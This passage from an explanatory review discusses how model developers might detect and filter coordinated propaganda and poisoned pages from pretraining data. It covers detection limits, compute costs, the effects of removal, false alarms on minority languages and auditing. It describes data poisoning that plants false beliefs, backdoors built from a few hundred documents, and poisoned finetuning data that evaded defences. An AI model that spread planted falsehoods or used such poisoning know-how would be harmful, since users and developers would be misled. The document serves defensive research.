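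AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. Catching 90% of machine text while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text requires a distance of at least 0.89.

The bound is a mathematical fact, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this assumption. In an artificial language simple enough for the distance to be calculated exactly, larger models came closer to the original. Larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to web text, but the researchers could estimate this only by sorting all tokens into five groups, which discards nearly everything a detector would use.

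Newer chatbots are trained to do more than imitate web text, and some of their writing remains easy to recognise. In the test by Karr and colleagues, for example, Pangram made few mistakes in telling old human abstracts from new ones that Gemini wrote from scratch. By the inequality above, the distance for that kind of text must be close to 1, apart from sampling error. Pangram failed on disguised text, but the distance there could still be large, since a better detector might succeed.

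Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Their example is a Twitter account with many posts. If all the posts are independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, provided it was not zero to begin with. For a single-text distance *δ* and a target AUROC of *ε*, the number of samples needed is on the order of

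*n* ≈ (1/*δ*²) log[1/(1 − *ε*)].

With a distance of 0.1 and a target of 0.95, the formula gives about 300 texts, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Halving the distance quadruples the number of texts.

In one of their experiments, using two passages instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores were normally distributed, combining two equally informative ones would give only about 81%, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to the gain. Their theory also covers dependent samples, but requires more of them.

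A longer text helps for the same reason as more texts. Janga and Zhan show that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average difference per token. They estimate that their surprisal detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text with a 5% false alarm rate. Binoculars, the best of the three detectors they tested, caught 59% of machine text at 200 tokens. They also found that a Binoculars threshold set on 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of ten-token human passages. Setting a separate threshold for each length reduced this to the intended 5%.

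Both theories assume one known distribution of human writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers many writers when the detector has no information about their individual styles. If a share *q* of them write within distance *δ* of machine text, a detector with sensitivity *s* must have an average false-alarm rate of at least *q*(*s* − *δ*). With *q* = 10%, *δ* = 0.05 and *s* = 80%, the minimum is 7.5%, and the false alarms could all fall on the same people.

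These values are illustrative, and Garland's argument that they are plausible relies on the high error rates of 2023 detectors. The admissions essays suggest less overlap, at least in that setting. GPTZero's false-alarm rate was no higher for international applicants, even though it flagged at least one essay from 56% of all applicants in 2025. But its sensitivity on those essays is unknown, so a smaller overlap is still possible.

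Sadasivan and colleagues describe the case of a web page judged alone, while a site with hundreds of pages is closer to the Twitter account. Detection is therefore more promising in a corpus than for a single student essay. A site's pages are not independent, though, and they may come from several writers and models. More pages make it possible to measure a site's style more precisely, but they don't show whether an honest person writes that way.

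A developer needs to distinguish planted pages from honest ones, and the same mathematics applies if *M* stands for the planted pages and *H* for the honest ones. If a campaign and thousands of honest businesses use the same chatbot, the distance in style may be close to zero, and more pages will hardly help. The distance could be much larger if the detector also uses what the pages claim, who links to them and when they appeared. Adding this information can never lower the limit on how well a detector can perform.

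### The cost of each check and the best order

A detector also has to be efficient enough to run on billions of pages. The most efficient trained classifiers use fastText, a tool that scores a document from its words and short phrases. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that a fastText classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs, whereas a classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 hours on a high-end GPU.

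Richer labels take more compute. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI used a model with half a billion parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents by subject, page type, quality and other categories. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours. The 32-billion-parameter model that produced the smaller model's training examples was about 50 times slower.

The table scales these results to a billion pages of 1,000 tokens each. The processors differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

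| Method | Basis for the estimate | Computing time for a billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and word-sequence statistics | Myakala and colleagues | 800–2,600 CPU-hours |
| fastText classifier | *Ultra-FineWeb* | 5,300 CPU-hours |
| Classifier built on a language model | *Ultra-FineWeb* | 400 GPU-hours |
| Detailed labels from a small language model | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 3,800 GPU-hours |
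| The same labels from the larger model | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 190,000 GPU-hours |
| Surprisal under three small models, first 256 tokens only | Myakala and colleagues | 0.9–1.8 million CPU-hours |

The last figure comes from slow, unoptimised code that scored one document at a time, so it exaggerates the cost of surprisal.

These differences favour running a check that needs little compute on every page, and a more compute-intensive one only on the pages the first check selects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to remove text about dangerous biology from a training set. A keyword search cleared 91.58% of documents, and a small language model reviewed the rest. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the small model used less than 1% as much computation as training did. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, that share would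 be about a tenth as large.

The first check most needs high sensitivity, because the pages it clears never reach the second. Suppose the first check catches 95% of planted pages and sends 10% of honest ones on to the second, which performs as the cancer classifier did in its second test. If their errors are independent, the two checks together catch 83% of planted pages and wrongly flag 0.09% of honest ones. If one page in 10,000 is planted, about 9% of the flagged pages would be planted, compared with 1% for the second check alone.

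Dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, but a developer looking for an unknown campaign has no keywords to search for. The first check would have to use more general signs, such as large clusters of near-copies or codes shared by supposedly independent sites. Because these signs are less specific, more pages would go on to the expensive check and the savings would be smaller. When Myakala and colleagues used a two-stage version of their method, they still had to run the expensive check on 37.6% of the text, so the cost fell by about 62%.

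The developer can also run the compute-heavy checks after ordinary filtering. At the speed of the small model in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelling the Allen Institute's original 252.6 billion documents would take about a million GPU-hours, compared with about 12,000 for the 3.15 billion documents in its final mix.

Sampling could reduce the computation further. With an error correlation of 0.1, 30 pages from a site provide about as much information as eight independent pages, and all 200 provide about as much as ten. Scoring 30 instead of 200 would save 85% of the computation and lose about a fifth of the information. A sample could easily miss a few planted pages on a large legitimate site, so sites that publish text from many outside contributors would still need every page checked.

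## What happens when suspect text is removed

Deleting the pages a detector flags is worthwhile only if the trained model learns fewer falsehoods and loses little accurate information. Researchers have measured the effects of removing low-quality pages, dangerous biology and individual facts, which gives some indication of what would happen if a developer removed the text of a political campaign.

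### Training on everything

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues argued that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data at all. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl. In the main comparison, they trained some models on a whole sample of 670 million tokens and others on what remained after one of five filters. The models could go through their text many times. The researchers mainly measured loss, the average surprisal on other text, where lower is better.

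With little training, models did worst when trained on the unfiltered sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better training on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. For four of the five filters, the smallest model showed no sign of eventually doing better on the unfiltered sample.

The researchers also added junk to the sample. Strings of invented words did little harm to large models, and extra web pages with their words in random order even improved them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words are related.

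These results don't settle whether to remove planted text, because loss and benchmark scores barely change when a model learns a few false beliefs. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a model on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals and another on matching true statements. The misinformed copy scored only 0.31 percentage points lower on MMLU, a 14,042-question test, and that difference could be due to chance. In a related experiment, training on false statements made the same base model prefer the wrong capital in 99.6% of direct tests.

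The crawl that Mohri and colleagues used also predates 2023, and they say it is unclear whether more machine-written text will do harm. Their advice is for future models. They estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would beat training on text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Developers therefore have reason to keep filtering for now, whether or not propaganda concerns them.

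### Errors that agree with one another

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks like good text. An experiment with small models in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that such text is especially hard to ignore when its errors are consistent. Each mathematical problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one training set and followed a consistent false rule in another. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability of the solutions being compared.

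With random errors in its training data, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. With the false rule, it did so 49% of the time, showing no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference in either case. Training with a different false rule did produce a preference for the truth, so consistency cannot fully explain the results. Still, a campaign that repeats one story is more like a consistent rule than a set of random errors, and a model's tolerance of junk text may not protect it from such a campaign.

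A simple model in the appendix to the paper by Mohri and colleagues shows when filtering helps. It assumes that a large model's confidence in an answer equals the share of the relevant training text that supports it. Let *p* be the share that supports the correct answer, *k*ₜ the proportion of that text the filter keeps, and *k*𝑓 the proportion of the wrong text it keeps. After filtering, the correct share is

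*p*′ = *pk*ₜ / [*pk*ₜ + (1 − *p*)*k*𝑓].

A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller proportion of the wrong text than of the correct text. Suppose half the pages on a subject are wrong. A detector that removes 87% of the wrong pages and 1% of the correct ones raises the correct share from 50% to 88%. A quality classifier that keeps 5% of the wrong pages and 1% of the correct ones lowers it to 17%. If Brandizzi's disputed count of Pravda documents in Nemotron's high-quality part is correct, it would be an example of the second case.

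### Removing a topic or a fact

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens to test whether removing a topic from the training data makes a model ignorant of it. The strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

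The filtered models showed no measurable loss on tests of other knowledge, reading or common sense. They were also slow to learn the missing material when the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens about it. But they could use the information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would after a web search.

General benchmarks can miss the loss of particular facts. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured such losses directly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with sentences related to 500 facts removed. They then tested the model in Persian on five-choice questions, so guessing would score 20%.

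| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences about other things | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | All | 26.0% |

Removing nearly 8% of the text at random did not lower the model's score on these questions, but removing a similar amount of text about their subjects lowered it by 14 percentage points. The harm from false alarms therefore depends more on which pages a filter deletes than on how many.

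Deleting only the sentences that stated a fact still let the model learn much of it, probably by piecing it together from the rest of the document. A developer who removes only the sentences that make a planted claim might likewise leave enough text for a model to learn the claim.

Removal may work less well against a general attitude than against a fact. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not broad tendencies. If they are right, filtering should work better against a false claim about a minor official than against a general slant towards a government. But the evidence on tendencies is mixed, since removing most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices in the experiment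 by Tice and colleagues.

### Who loses from false alarms

When a filter wrongly deletes Persian pages, English text may not make up for the loss. Oji and colleagues compared facts about globally famous subjects with facts about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. A typical globally famous subject appeared about 196,000 times in the English training text, and a typical Persian subject only 284 times. The model trained without Persian sentences about these subjects correctly answered 60.6% of the English questions about globally famous subjects, but only 21.1% of the Persian-related ones, about the same as guessing.

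The researchers also report that facts the model knew in English carried over to Persian less often when they were Persian-related (25.0% against 41.5%). That comparison is weak because the model knew only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts in English. The low English score is better evidence that a model may be able to learn about a small language community's writers, towns and politicians only from that community's own pages.

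False alarms are more common in some kinds of honest text, such as pages that mix languages and, with some detectors, writing in the author's second language. O'Brien and colleagues cite four earlier studies of cultural bias in content moderation. Removing too much text can also discard useful facts, as Myakala and colleagues saw in their small training test of SynthSentry.

Checks on infrastructure put dissident outlets at particular risk of removal. A banned newspaper may publish the same articles at several addresses to get around blocking, hide the names of its reporters and use a server abroad. A covert network has similar features. A state broadcaster needs none of this and can publish under its own name at one address.

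Such errors can increase the government's share of the remaining text. State media supply 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2. If a filter kept all of those and wrongly removed 30% of the other pages, the state's share would rise to 11.5%, even though the filter had no political purpose.

A developer can limit the damage by setting a separate threshold for each language and having people who read the language check a sample of the flagged pages. For the smallest languages, these readers might be able to check every flagged page because there are so few.

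### Whether a filter can be politically neutral

A common objection is that filtering out ideological text is itself ideological. Someone has to decide which views count as propaganda, and a company that deletes pages because they blame NATO for the war in Ukraine takes a side in a political dispute. If a few companies make similar choices, the same opinions could be missing from all their models.

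One reply is that developers can screen for hidden coordination regardless of viewpoint. Presenting two hundred coordinated sites as independent misleads readers about how many people hold a view, even if the view is correct. The rule would apply equally to pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian networks that used the same methods.

This is a better standard than judging opinions, but applying it still requires judgement. The Hanover Institute names its sponsor at the foot of each page, where many readers will miss it. Chinese newspapers publish under their own names but don't disclose that some of their articles follow a government script. Charities and political parties give supporters text to post as their own. A developer would have to decide how much disclosure is enough in each case, and political sympathies could influence that decision.

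A neutral rule can also produce a biased detector, for example if most of the known networks in the detector's training data are Russian. A developer could test for this by rewriting planted pages to support the opposite side, keeping the style and the links between sites the same, and checking whether the scores change. The developer could also compare false-alarm rates for honest pages with opposing views. Unequal numbers of deletions would not prove bias, because one side may run more covert networks.

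Strict neutrality also leaves openly published state media in place, however much they influence a model. Developers who want to reduce that influence would have to make an openly political choice about which sources deserve more weight.

### Alternatives to deletion

Giving flagged pages less weight instead of deleting them reduces the harm from false alarms but keeps more of the planted text. Suppose a subject has 60 honest pages and 40 planted ones, and a detector flags 12% of the honest pages and 87% of the planted ones. Deleting the flagged pages lowers the planted share from 40% to 9%. Keeping them at a tenth of their normal weight lowers it to 14%, and every honest page keeps some influence. Lower weight is a poor defence against backdoors, though, since a few hundred documents can be enough to create one.

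Developers could also keep the pages and label their sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training models with each page's web address placed before its text. With 33% less data, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched one trained in the usual way. The benefit seems to come mainly from grouping pages by source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed quality scores also speed up training, while coarse labels do not. However, in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short passage.

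Faster training does not show that a model trusts labelled propaganda less. *Taken out of context* (2023) comes closer to testing this. It describes finetuning models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, along with examples that agreed more often with one of them. The models learned to give the more reliable publication's answer. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that a notice calling a document false had little effect unless the claim was egregious, possibly because the notice gave models no evidence of which source was right.

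Longer annotations have had more success with values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept harmful documents and inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into them and an equal amount of harmless text. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training, while deleting the harmful documents brought no such improvement. The benefit depended on later training in a matching style, and the experiment did not test factual beliefs. If a detector wrongly flags a page, annotating it also does less damage than deleting it, because the page stays in the corpus.

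*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine suspect knowledge to a designated set of a model's parameters, which the developer can later remove. Unlabelled documents on the suspect topic also mainly changed those parameters during training, so the method may still work when some suspect pages go unlabelled. This might not work for planted text that resembles ordinary news.

Adding accurate text can help, but it may not undo all the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that wrongly reported more than 180 arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of these models' 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. The corrected posts replaced the false ones, so this does not show what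 happens when both are in the corpus. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on capitals, later training on the truth restored the correct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

Developers can also audit the model after training, but simple questions may miss the effect of planted text. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a program asked a model seven yes-or-no questions and used the answers to choose a country's capital from eight cities. After training on false statements, one small model still passed a direct test on 15 of 33 facts. Those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Between two models trained on true statements, the choice changed this way in only about three games.

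The bushfire models also sometimes stopped giving the false number but kept repeating the story about arson. Auditors who asked only how many people police had arrested would have missed this. A better audit would also include requests for summaries and briefings without mentioning the claim, since 13 of the 15 false answers came from prompts that said nothing about arson. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned finetuning data survived eleven data-level defences, and recommends also auditing models after training and examining their internals.

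### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how the largest companies screen their data. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they checked the results. The developers' statements concerned harmful content in general, so they do not show whether any of the companies looks for coordinated political text.

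Developers of open models reveal much more. The Allen Institute's account of Olmo 3 describes its filters in enough detail to show that none tests for hidden coordination between sites.

Companies that keep a detector secret could still publish how many pages they remove in each language, the false-alarm rates they measured on honest pages, and how often reviewers overturn a flag. They could also let outside auditors examine the deleted pages under a confidentiality agreement. This would help outsiders judge whether a filter treats small languages and opposing political views fairly, without showing operators how to evade it.
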